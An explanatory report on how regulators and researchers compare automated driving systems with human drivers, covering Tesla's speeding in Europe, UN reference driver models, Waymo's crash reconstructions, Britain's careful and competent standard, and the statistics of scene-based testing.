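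However, Tesla does want its system to resemble human drivers in this respect. *Article 39*, Tesla's case for European approval, explains that the system learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla also asks for permission to let the car exceed the detected speed limit where this suits the surrounding traffic. To support this request, it examined 708 moments when its European test cars were exceeding the detected limit. Excluding low speeds left 680 cases, and the car was faster than the median of the surrounding vehicles in only 12 of them.

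This shows that the car was rarely faster than the traffic around it, but not that its speed was safe. Each case had to include at least one other vehicle ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction. A car can't drive faster than the one it is following for long, so this result was likely in many cases. The sample also leaves out empty streets, and johanna.be found higher average speeds in free-flowing traffic.

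More importantly, the surrounding drivers may all be speeding. The rate of speeding on urban roads is between 35% and 75%, depending on the country, according to conclusions from a 2020 seminar published by the Global Road Safety Facility (2023). In the Sarajevo simulator study, people also sped in about half of the normal runs. Suppose the recorded driver speeds in 70 of 100 low-speed zones. A system that speeds in the same 70 zones matches the human in all 100, while one that always obeys the limit matches in only 30. Testers who use this comparison to choose between the two systems will choose the worse one.

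Comparing manoeuvres would not detect the speeding, because following a van at 44 km/h counts as the same decision as following it at 30 km/h. Speed limits therefore need a separate check against the law. Testers would notice the attempts to overtake cyclists only if the human drivers in the reference data had stayed behind them.

Regulators have objected to the speeding itself. A Swedish transport authority recommended voting against Europe-wide approval of the system, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the EU should reject two of the system's speed functions. In November, the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's request to cut the margin by which the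 system can exceed speed limits in Europe from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). As of 1 December, ETSC expected that EU member states might vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December (*Q&A*, 2026).

The smaller margin may not solve the problem in Brussels. If the software correctly detects the 30 km/h limit, the margin lowers the car's maximum speed from 45 to 33 km/h. But if the software mistakes the limit for 50, the car can still drive at up to 55.

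### Predictability as a safety benefit

Supporters of human-like driving can reply that a car is safer when other people know what to expect from it. Some evidence supports this for speed. A UN working party's report on GlobalAutoRegs describes research presented by a representative of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found that roads with larger differences in speed between vehicles had more crashes. A car driving at 30 km/h while everyone else drives at 45 adds to those differences.

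But this doesn't necessarily mean that an automated car should speed. Speed differences would also shrink if the other drivers slowed down, and the same representative concluded that managing the speed of all vehicles was more effective than managing only some. The European Transport Safety Council's representative replied that nothing justified letting drivers set a speed above the limit. The seminar conclusions also include the council's estimate that reducing average speeds by 1 km/h on all EU roads would save about 2,000 lives a year.

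A system has more reason to drive as people do when they follow a convention that protects everyone. CleanTechnica (2026) describes a video of the Tesla system on narrow Dutch roads that have no centre line. When two cars meet, drivers normally move to the right, over the dotted line at the edge. The Tesla tended to stay inside the line, and oncoming cars almost had to leave the road. This is only one video, but it shows how a system can create danger when it doesn't do what local drivers expect.

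Unfamiliar mistakes are also a problem for the person supervising the car. After testing the Tesla system for 100 days, researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) wrote that some errors were surprising and sometimes dangerous because an experienced driver wouldn't make them. The car began to weave almost every time it approached a small bridge that most people drive over without thinking. A supervisor who expects the car to have trouble where people do would not be prepared for that.

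Tesla's crash figures don't show whether driving like a human makes a car safer. The company reports that major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with the system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. A person was supervising the system throughout, and Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather or traffic density. Even if the system caused the whole reduction, it might have done so by monitoring the road constantly, which human drivers don't do.

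It also matters who benefits when the system drives like a human. When a car moves over on a narrow Dutch road, both drivers are safer and nobody else is worse off. If it matches the speed of speeding cars in a 30 km/h zone, the drivers may benefit from smaller differences in speed, but a pedestrian who steps into the road is more likely to die.

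## Should the reference be an ordinary driver or a careful one?

Drivers who speed through a 30 km/h zone are a poor standard for an automated car, but it isn't obvious who would be a better one. The *average driver* is a statistical figure covering everyone on the road. In its consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government points out that this includes people who can drive well but aren't always careful, and people who are distracted, impaired or drunk. An *attentive and sober driver* has none of these impairments but may still tailgate or speed. A *competent and careful driver* is a legal standard for how people ought to drive, so testers can't find it by counting what most people do. British law already judges human driving against this standard, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

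Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 drivers each meet the same hazard once.

| Drivers | Number | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted, tired or drunk | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Attentive and sober, but not always careful | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Attentive, sober and careful | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 83 | 8.3% |

A system that crashes in 3% of simulations of this hazard is much safer than the average driver. It is also slightly safer than the attentive and sober drivers taken together, 3.7% of whom crash (33 in 900). But it crashes three times as often as the careful drivers.

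People who favour the average driver as the standard can point out that if this system replaced all 1,000 drivers, crashes would fall from 83 to 30. A regulator who insisted on the careful drivers' rate of 1% would have to accept 53 more crashes until somebody built a better system. This argument holds only if the system replaces good and bad drivers alike. If only the 300 careful drivers bought it, their crashes would rise from 3 to 9. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, has warned that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide differences in experience and impairment.

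The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public to consider three safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. Some thought all three standards were too low.

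The standard also affects how testers judge single decisions. In the van scene, the system that overtook made the same choice as 35% of the 20 drivers, but only 8% of the cautious drivers among them. A legal standard could rule out overtaking even if all 20 had done it, because the Highway Code tells drivers not to overtake if there is any doubt.

### The two driver models in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on highways. An annex to the regulation defines "competent and careful" through two *reference driver models*, programs that specify how a defined human driver would respond. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how testers simulate the same situation with the automated system and with a model. A collision counts as unpreventable if the model crashes;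 otherwise it counts as preventable, and the system should avoid it too. The models cover three situations: a slower car cuts in from the next lane, a car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes unexpectedly.

In a cut-in, the driver in the first model, the competent and careful driver model (CCDM), reacts only once the other car is more than 0.375 metres to either side of the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to move to the brake. After these 1.15 seconds, the driver brakes as soon as the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to a hard 7.6 metres per second squared and stays there. The regulation gives no sources for these values, although the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has published some background to them.

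The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), predicts where both cars are going. It first checks whether the other car is moving into the ego vehicle's path, and then whether the ego vehicle would get dangerously close to it. If both checks indicate a risk, the model calculates two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far the situation departs from careful, defensive driving and one for how close a collision is. While the second number is 0, the model brakes at 4 metres per second squared multiplied by the first number, so a value of 0.5 means gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared. When the second number is above 0, the braking can reach 6 metres per second squared.

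Neither model simulates steering, so a tester can use them to check whether a driver could have braked in time, but not to judge whether overtaking the van was a good choice.

### One cut-in, three drivers

In this invented example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) on a highway. A car in the next lane, travelling at 20 metres per second, starts to move into the ego vehicle's lane at 1 metre per second. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars are 1.8 metres wide. When the other car leaves its wandering zone, it is 18 metres ahead, and the gap is shrinking by 10 metres every second.

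The CCDM starts to react at this moment, and the other car touches the lane line about half a second later. The CCDM begins to brake 1.15 seconds after it starts to react, when the gap is 6.5 metres. It needs 9.5 metres to slow to the other car's speed, so it hits the car while still going 6.7 metres per second faster. The collision therefore counts as unpreventable.

At this speed difference, the CCDM closes 11.5 metres while reacting and 9.5 metres while braking, so it can avoid a collision only if the gap is at least 21 metres when the car leaves its wandering zone.

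Now suppose that a human driver brakes just as hard but starts half a second earlier. The gap is then 11.5 metres, and the driver avoids the crash with 2 metres to spare. For this driver, the boundary is 16 metres instead of 21. Now suppose that the FSM brakes at its maximum of 6 metres per second squared as soon as the car leaves its wandering zone. The FSM needs 10.7 metres and has more than 7 to spare.

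The system under test starts braking 0.9 seconds after the car leaves its wandering zone, and brakes as hard as the CCDM does. It has 9 metres and needs 9.5, so it also crashes.

| Reference | Starts braking after | Result | Verdict on the system's crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDM | 1.15 s | Crash | Unpreventable |
| Faster human driver | 0.65 s | 2 m to spare | Preventable |
| FSM | 0 s | 7 m to spare | Preventable |

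The same driving passes against the first reference and fails against the other two. Regulation 157 allows guidance from either of its two models, so it doesn't determine which result is right.

### Do the models react like competent and careful drivers?

The half-second in this example comes from a study by Olleja and colleagues, who examined how the two models would have performed in dangerous cut-ins that human drivers survived. They used recordings from SHRP2, an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors over two years.

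A search of the SHRP2 data produced 685 cut-ins, of which only three were crashes and the rest near-crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51. It dropped events in slow traffic or on sharper curves, events that didn't look dangerous, and events in which the driver steered instead of braking or was distracted. Olleja and colleagues removed another 13, mostly because the video was too poor. The remaining 38 were all near-crashes, so the study doesn't show how the models would perform in situations where the human driver failed to avoid a crash.

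The researchers reconstructed the other car's path by manually drawing boxes around it in the video, and used radar to correct the distances where they could. They then removed the human driver's response. From the moment the driver began to slow down, the simulated ego vehicle kept its speed until one of the models triggered braking. The other car repeated its recorded path, as in log replay.

Without any braking, 24 of the 38 near-crashes became crashes. The other 14 would have ended without contact anyway, so they can't show whether a model prevents collisions.

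| | Human drivers | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The CCDM braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it responded. In its three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly. Olleja and colleagues attribute the late braking to the model's fixed threshold and delay. The modelled driver takes 1.15 seconds to respond whether the other car drifts over or swerves, but people probably respond faster when a situation is more urgent.

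The FSM reacted earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and in five of them by more than 2 seconds. It once braked for a car still two lanes away. A driver that reacts this early avoids crashes, but it also brakes for cars that stay in their lane.

The test may exaggerate how slow the CCDM is. Olleja and colleagues counted the human's response from the moment the car slowed at 0.2 metres per second squared, which a driver can cause by easing off the accelerator, so part of the half-second may be the time people took to move from one pedal to the other. The number of crashes is also small, at three of the 24 events that required a response (12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 31%).

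On the other hand, Olleja and colleagues believe that the human drivers in the sample were about as safe as average drivers or somewhat less safe. Two-thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers, and SHRP2 mostly found its near-crashes by looking for sudden braking or swerving, which a more careful driver might not have needed. If Olleja and colleagues are right, a model of a competent and careful driver should have reacted earlier than these people, but the CCDM reacted later. Leaving out distracted drivers makes the sample safer, but SHRP2 listed distraction as a factor in only 6.3% of the 685 cut-ins.

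Mattas and colleagues had already applied both models to highD, the drone recordings from German highways, in 2022. Olleja and colleagues report that the FSM often responded in those recordings even when the cars in the next lane never crossed the line. The two studies therefore agree that the FSM is very sensitive. Everyday traffic is useful for finding needless braking but reveals little about late braking, because braking half a second later rarely makes a difference there. The CCDM's weakness became obvious only in near-crashes.

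It also matters who did the testing. Olleja and colleagues cite the 2022 study as the source of the FSM, so in that study the FSM's developers were testing their own model. Olleja and colleagues worked at two universities with money from Swedish government agencies and industry partners, and Volvo Cars paid for part of Markkula's work.

As a standard for approval, the CCDM can be too lenient and the FSM too strict. A manufacturer whose system crashes where the CCDM crashes can call the collision unpreventable even if ordinary people avoid it. A regulator using the FSM might require a system to avoid collisions that no human could have prevented. A regulator who cares only about safety may still prefer the FSM, but a system built to brake whenever the FSM does could annoy its passengers and surprise the driver behind. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing such models on both crashes and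 near-crashes, and checking when they brake as well as whether they crash.

Cornelisse (2025) wrote in *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, after a 2025 workshop on the subject, that researchers had become quite good at modelling normal driving but still struggled with rare, high-stakes situations. This is probably because there is little data and people respond to danger in very different ways.

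### Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes

In 2021, Waymo tested its system in situations where human drivers had failed. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life*, the company collected the records of every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 and left out those in conditions its cars didn't drive in. Engineers rebuilt the remaining 72 from reports by the police and the state's transport department. They had to infer the vehicles' movements because no sensor-equipped car had recorded them.

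Many of the crashes involved two vehicles, so Waymo simulated its system in each role. In 52 simulations, the system replaced the driver who started the conflict, for instance by running a red light. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond.

| Role of the system | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responded to it | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

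In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind while it was stopped or moving at a steady speed. The four less severe crashes all happened at intersections where another vehicle turned across the Waymo car's path.

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because any law-abiding driver would probably have avoided most of these 52 crashes. A car that stops at red lights and obeys the speed limit will not repeat a crash caused by somebody who did neither. This row comes close to the Law Commissions' second standard, a driver who doesn't cause accidents through their own fault.

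The second row is more informative, but it has no human result to compare with. Waymo selected the cases because people had died in them, so the human drivers avoided none of the 72 crashes. Other drivers in Chandler had presumably avoided crashes in similar conflicts, but the study didn't include those cases. It also couldn't reveal crashes that the system would cause in situations people handle easily.

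A model of a good human driver can supply the missing comparison. If the model avoided 15 of the 39 crashes in the responding role, the system's record of avoiding 32 would be strong evidence that it responds better than an attentive person. If the model avoided 31, the system would have almost no advantage.

Waymo researchers have developed a model for this purpose called NIEON, which Olleja and colleagues describe as a non-impaired driver with their "eyes on the conflict". The model starts from what the driver expects the other road user to do, rather than starting a clock when a car crosses a fixed boundary. As the other car's behaviour contradicts this expectation, the driver revises their beliefs, and the surprise leads them to respond. In the cut-in example, the driver expects the other car to stay in its lane. A drift of 40 centimetres could still be ordinary wandering, so the driver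 needs more time to become convinced that the car is changing lanes. If the car swerves, the evidence builds up quickly and the response should come sooner. The CCDM does not adjust in this way. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering NIEON for future benchmarks, but they did not test it on their 38 near-crashes.

A driver can be attentive without being careful. NIEON models when a person responds to a conflict, but not how fast they were driving or how much room they had left before it began. Similarly, the two UN models in the study by Olleja and colleagues started with the real driver's speed and position. A careful driver might have slowed down before passing a line of slower cars and never had to brake hard. Waymo similarly reports that its own system, in the responding role, avoided the vast majority of the crashes through smooth driving rather than emergency braking. A test that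 starts with the cut-in misses any precautions the driver took before it.

Waymo built the system, ran the study and developed the model of the human driver. It also supplied the data for some of the evidence from real roads rather than simulations. The British consultation cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, and a study of insurance claims that found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The consultation takes these results as evidence that Waymo's cars do better than the average human driver, which is a lower standard than the one Britain has chosen.

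### The UN's new regulation

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for global rules on automated driving systems in June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that it voted twice on identical rules because countries belong to two agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada are not members and voted under a 1998 agreement that has no such recognition.

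The rules were not yet in force in early December 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement that they had six months to object to the new Regulation 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The British government explains in *Automated vehicles* that the new regulation requires systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, but only as a general concept. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must support their claims with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. They must also present a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after approval than on strict pass/fail tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains in *Draft Guidance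 and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

This leaves open how a manufacturer should show that its system is as good as a competent and careful driver. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance that would ask manufacturers to explain how they define and apply the concept (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A further proposal, summarised in the same document, would let them compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine methods, with no method presumed better. Anyone who used data on human drivers would have to select, process and interpret it appropriately. A full guidance document went to the World Forum's session in November.

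The proposed guidance would therefore allow a comparison with human drivers but not require one. A manufacturer could use an agreement rate to support a specific claim, such as that its cars yield at roundabouts as competent drivers do. It would have to justify treating the drivers in the comparison as competent and careful, because ordinary recordings don't establish that they were.

Regulation 157 still applies to lane keeping systems. A UN working party adopted amendments to it in September 2026, but according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, they concern safety management and use of the systems in several countries, not the two driver models.

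### Britain's "careful and competent" standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer with them than without them. The system in the first example, with its crash rate of 3%, would fail the first aim but could achieve the second if it replaced a typical mix of drivers.

The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 to put these aims into practice. *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) gives 9 September as the deadline for comments. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027. The draft sets a standard "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported a careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.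 Some critics considered it too low for machines that don't get tired or drunk. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or found a way to measure one.

The draft describes careful and competent driving through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and interacting safely with other people. British agencies have adapted the framework driving examiners use to assess drivers so that it applies to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for lane keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Such a person could also supply the reference decisions for recorded scenes. A few examiners would represent the intended standard better than a large crowd of ordinary drivers, although they might still disagree about the van.

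The tenth principle sets conditions for comparisons with human drivers, which implies that the government will accept them as evidence. The data must come from comparable places and circumstances, and must represent drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. Recordings from Boston or Chinese cities would hardly qualify on their own. Testers using data from the Sarajevo simulator study would have to exclude the 28 of 55 normal runs in which drivers broke the speed limit.

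These conditions would stop a system from getting credit for speeding along with everyone else. But testers who apply them mechanically will also discard the driver who crossed a solid line to get around a fallen tree. Many logs also don't show whether a driver was tired or distracted, so testers would need cameras inside the car or would have to recruit suitable drivers themselves.

The government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It expects the first British deployments to be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collisions can be counted only after the vehicle is on the road. Police records also miss some collisions, which makes it hard to calculate a reliable human collision rate for a particular area.

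## How many scenes are needed, and which ones?

A company whose first deployment is too small to measure safety by counting crashes can still test its system on recorded scenes. Suppose reviewers judge every decision the system makes in 1,000 scenes and find none dangerous. The system may still make dangerous decisions, but rarely enough that none appeared in those scenes.

### The rule of three

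Let p be the probability that the system makes a dangerous decision in a scene. If the scenes are independent, the probability that it completes n of them without a dangerous decision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that would make this probability smaller than 5%. The limit is therefore the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

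p ≈ 3 / n.

If a system makes no dangerous decisions in n independent scenes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of dangerous decisions is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 scenes, the limit is 0.3%. A system that makes a dangerous decision in one scene out of 500 still has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 scenes without one. If testers find one dangerous decision, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if they find two, to about 6.3/n.

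The rule doesn't apply if engineers have already used the scenes to improve the system. If they keep rerunning the same 1,000 scenes and fixing errors until no errors are left, the error-free result is guaranteed and is no evidence about other scenes.

### Scenes from the same drive

Two scenes are independent if the result in one doesn't help to predict the result in the other. Neighbouring moments of a drive aren't independent because almost nothing changes between them. The yielding test by Huang, Liu and colleagues, for example, had 11,583 points but only 188 sequences. If a test of that size found no dangerous decisions, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.026% based on the points and a much more realistic 1.6% based on the sequences.

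Even scenes several minutes apart can share the same weather, roads and recorded driver. If each drive supplies m scenes, and the results of any two scenes from the same drive have a correlation of ρ, then n scenes are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose 1,000 scenes come from 50 drives, with 20 scenes each, and ρ is 0.2. They are worth about 208 independent scenes, which raises the limit from 0.3% to 1.4%. A test without errors can't reveal ρ, so testers would have to estimate it from something more common, such as disagreements with the human drivers. It is simpler to take one scene from each drive.

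### From scenes to miles

Crash statistics are usually per mile, so comparing them with a rate per scene requires some assumptions. Suppose that each scene covers a tenth of a mile (15 seconds at 24 mph), that the scenes are a random sample of the driving the system will do, and that one dangerous decision in 100 leads to a crash. These numbers are invented. The limit for 1,000 clean scenes then becomes

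0.003 / 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0003 crashes per mile,

or 300 per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that human drivers in four American urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, not counting freeways. A system with 1,000 clean scenes could therefore still crash 74 times as often as people do. Bringing the limit down to the human rate would take about 74,000 clean scenes, or 740,000 if one dangerous decision in ten led to a crash.

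The rule of three also applies to distances. If people drive about 210 million kilometres between fatal accidents, as Ajanovic and colleagues estimated, a fleet would have to drive 630 million kilometres without one to show that its rate is no higher.

Many test sets are not random samples of driving. The *WOD-E2E* scenes, for instance, come from situations that make up a tiny fraction of ordinary driving. Dividing the errors in such a set by the miles it covers would greatly exaggerate how often the system errs on the road.

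### Oversampling dangerous scenes

There is a good reason to select dangerous scenes anyway. Suppose that in 1% of scenes in ordinary traffic, somebody else's mistake forces the driver to react. A random sample of 1,000 scenes would contain only about ten of these hazards. Testers can instead pick 500 hazardous and 500 routine scenes, choosing at random within each group, and correct for this afterwards. If a group makes up a share P of ordinary traffic and a share q of the test, each of its scenes gets the weight

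w = P / q.

The weight is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 for a hazardous scene and 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 for a routine one. To estimate the rate on the road, testers add up the weights of the scenes with a dangerous decision and divide by 1,000. The results for two invented systems are:

| System | Errors in 500 hazardous scenes | Errors in 500 routine scenes | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
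| D | 10 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.40% |

E makes fewer errors in the test, but its estimated error rate on the road is 20 times D's because routine scenes are much more common. The test still does not prove that D is better, because by the rule of three, 500 routine scenes without an error rule out only error rates above 0.6% in such scenes. Replacing routine scenes with hazardous ones makes the test more informative about hazards but less so about everyday driving.

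The calculation depends on knowing how common the hazards are. If they make up 3% of traffic instead of 1%, D's estimated rate triples to 0.06%. Anyone who picks interesting scenes from a log without recording how many others they skipped can't calculate the weights. Engineers can still use those scenes to find faults, but not to estimate an error rate on the road, and they may conclude that E is the safer system.

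### Virginia Tech's 118 scenes

Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, tried to represent American driving with a very small set of weighted scenes. They used SHRP2, the same study of volunteer drivers that Olleja and colleagues used for their near-crashes. They randomly selected about 300,000 segments of 15 seconds, in proportion to how long each person had driven. These segments cover about 31,000 of the database's 33 million miles, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles*. Such a sample contains hardly any crashes, so they added serious and police-reportable crashes from the whole database, except those involving only one vehicle.

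They then removed segments with missing data, very low or very high speeds, or a nearest vehicle more than 60 metres away. This discarded about four-fifths of the ordinary segments, leaving 55,920 of them and 90 crashes. Because of the distance filter, the final set can't represent driving on an empty road.

Qian and colleagues described each scene with 48 numbers, 28 for the car's own speed and acceleration and 20 for the position and relative speed of the nearest vehicle. They measured the similarity of two scenes z and z′ with a function such as

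K(z, z′) = exp(−|z − z′|² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical scenes and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ determines how quickly similarity falls as the scenes become more different. A small neural network assigned each scene a score so as to favour scenes that differ from one another, and a random draw based on these scores picked 118 scenes. The researchers had set this number at half the square root of the number of available scenes. They then calculated a weight for each scene so that the weighted set resembled the full collection as closely as possible.

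Of the 118 selected scenes, 77 were among the most unusual 1% of the collection, and the selection included all six of the most extreme scenes. Of the five competing methods, one produced more variety than this selection but matched ordinary driving much less closely, while three matched ordinary driving more closely but had much less variety.

A tester would run the system through the 118 scenes and estimate its crash rate as

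Γ × Σ λⱼIⱼ / Σ λⱼdⱼ.

Here Iⱼ is 1 if the system crashes in scene j and 0 otherwise, λⱼ is the scene's weight, and dⱼ is its length. The factor Γ corrects for the added crashes and the discarded segments. Dividing the result by the human crash rate in SHRP2, about 2.7 per million miles, gives the *scaling risk*. A value of 2 means the system is twice as risky as human drivers.

Qian and colleagues calculated the scaling risk for two invented sets of five crashes, without testing a real driving system. The risk was 0.0001 when the crashes happened in rare scenes and 13.9 when they happened in common ones. The difference shows how much the weights matter. It also shows a weakness of the method, because a system that crashed in 5 of 118 scenes could be rated 10,000 times safer than a person.

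As a check, the researchers entered the human drivers' own crashes, which should give a scaling risk of 1. The result was 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.14. The check used the same database as the weights, so it doesn't show that the method would work on other data. The interval is also too wide for testers to distinguish a system half as risky as a person from one three times as risky.

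The formula also seems too lenient towards crashes in ordinary scenes. Γ makes sense for the human crashes, since they came from all 33 million miles while the ordinary segments came from only 31,000. But Γ also reduces the estimate when a system crashes in an ordinary segment, and the researchers had not oversampled those. In the example with a scaling risk of 13.9, three of the five scenes together carried more than 6% of the total weight. The segments average about a tenth of a mile, so a system that crashed in 6% of ordinary segments would crash about once every 1.7 miles, roughly 200,000 times as often as people do.

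### Michigan's test of Autoware

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Autoware, a real open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. They gave the software the exact positions of other road users, so its failures were not due to faulty sensors.

One part of the test, similar to a driving licence exam, has 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road, which represent 71.5% of urban crashes. The researchers used recorded traffic to decide which versions of each scenario to include. For the cut-in, they examined 11,701 examples and graded possible test cases by how hard the car would have to brake compared with human drivers. They left out trivial cases and those in which a collision was unavoidable. The system drove each case three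 times, and a single collision meant failing the whole scenario.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. (One sentence in the paper says eight, but the results table shows six.) It avoided a collision in 499 of the 723 cases, or 69%. It did so in all 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crossing, but in only 7 of the 33 where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. An overall pass rate would not show this difference.

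In the other part, Autoware drove laps in simulated traffic. The simulated drivers sometimes overlooked vehicles or traffic lights, and Liu and colleagues adjusted how often this happened until the crash rate was realistic, at 2.93 per million miles compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. At that rate, dangerous situations would be too rare for an efficient test, so the simulator made dangerous manoeuvres more likely and gave the resulting crashes less weight. For example, if a driver would pull out in front of Autoware once in 100,000 opportunities and the simulator raises this to 3 in 100, a resulting crash counts as 1/3,000 of a crash. If the simulator changes the probabilities at several moments, the weight of the lap is the product of P/q over those moments, where P is the original probability of what the driver did and q is the changed one.

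The simulator generates the traffic, so these weights are known exactly, unlike those for hand-picked recordings. But the estimated crash rate is realistic only if the simulated drivers make mistakes the way real drivers do.

After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. They acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems. They also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving in two of the licence scenarios on the real track, and it passed all ten cases. Even if those cases had been a random sample, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above 26%.

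### What recordings cannot contain

The simulated laps revealed faults that testing on recordings of human driving would probably have missed. At one roundabout, another car edged into Autoware's path, and Autoware planned a new path around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which resulted from Autoware's own earlier decisions. The developers have since fixed this fault. In another case, Autoware stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going. A log from that intersection might contain the same two cars, but it would not show the drivers stuck behind Autoware or what they would do next.

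Recordings of human traffic also contain no encounters between two cars running the same software. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor collisions in the spring of 2023 in which one Cruise robotaxi sideswiped another. Adding more recordings of human drivers would not fill this gap, because the rule of three applies only to the kind of traffic the scenes came from.

Crashes are rare in recordings of real traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore used AI models to turn ordinary nuScenes recordings into more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenes, based on reconstructions of real crashes and American statistics about crash types. The differences between five planners were clearer in these scenes than in the original recordings. This helps to find weaknesses, but a realistic mix of crash types doesn't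 show how many miles a car would drive before it met one of these scenes.

### Counting crashes on the road

Once driverless cars are in service, researchers can count their crashes. Teoh and colleagues work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. They compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

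The main difficulty in comparing robotaxis with human drivers was that robotaxi companies had to report even slight contact, whereas about half of all human crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo car.

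| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 222 billion |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but this was based on only two crashes. Part of the difference in injury crashes arises because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could get hurt.

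Where the cars drove may also explain some of the overall difference. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways for both groups, but they compared Waymo's service areas with entire urban areas. Feng Guo, one of the researchers behind the 118 scenes, warns in Virginia Tech's article that companies choose safe environments for their first deployments. The human rate also describes the average driver rather than a careful one, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe".

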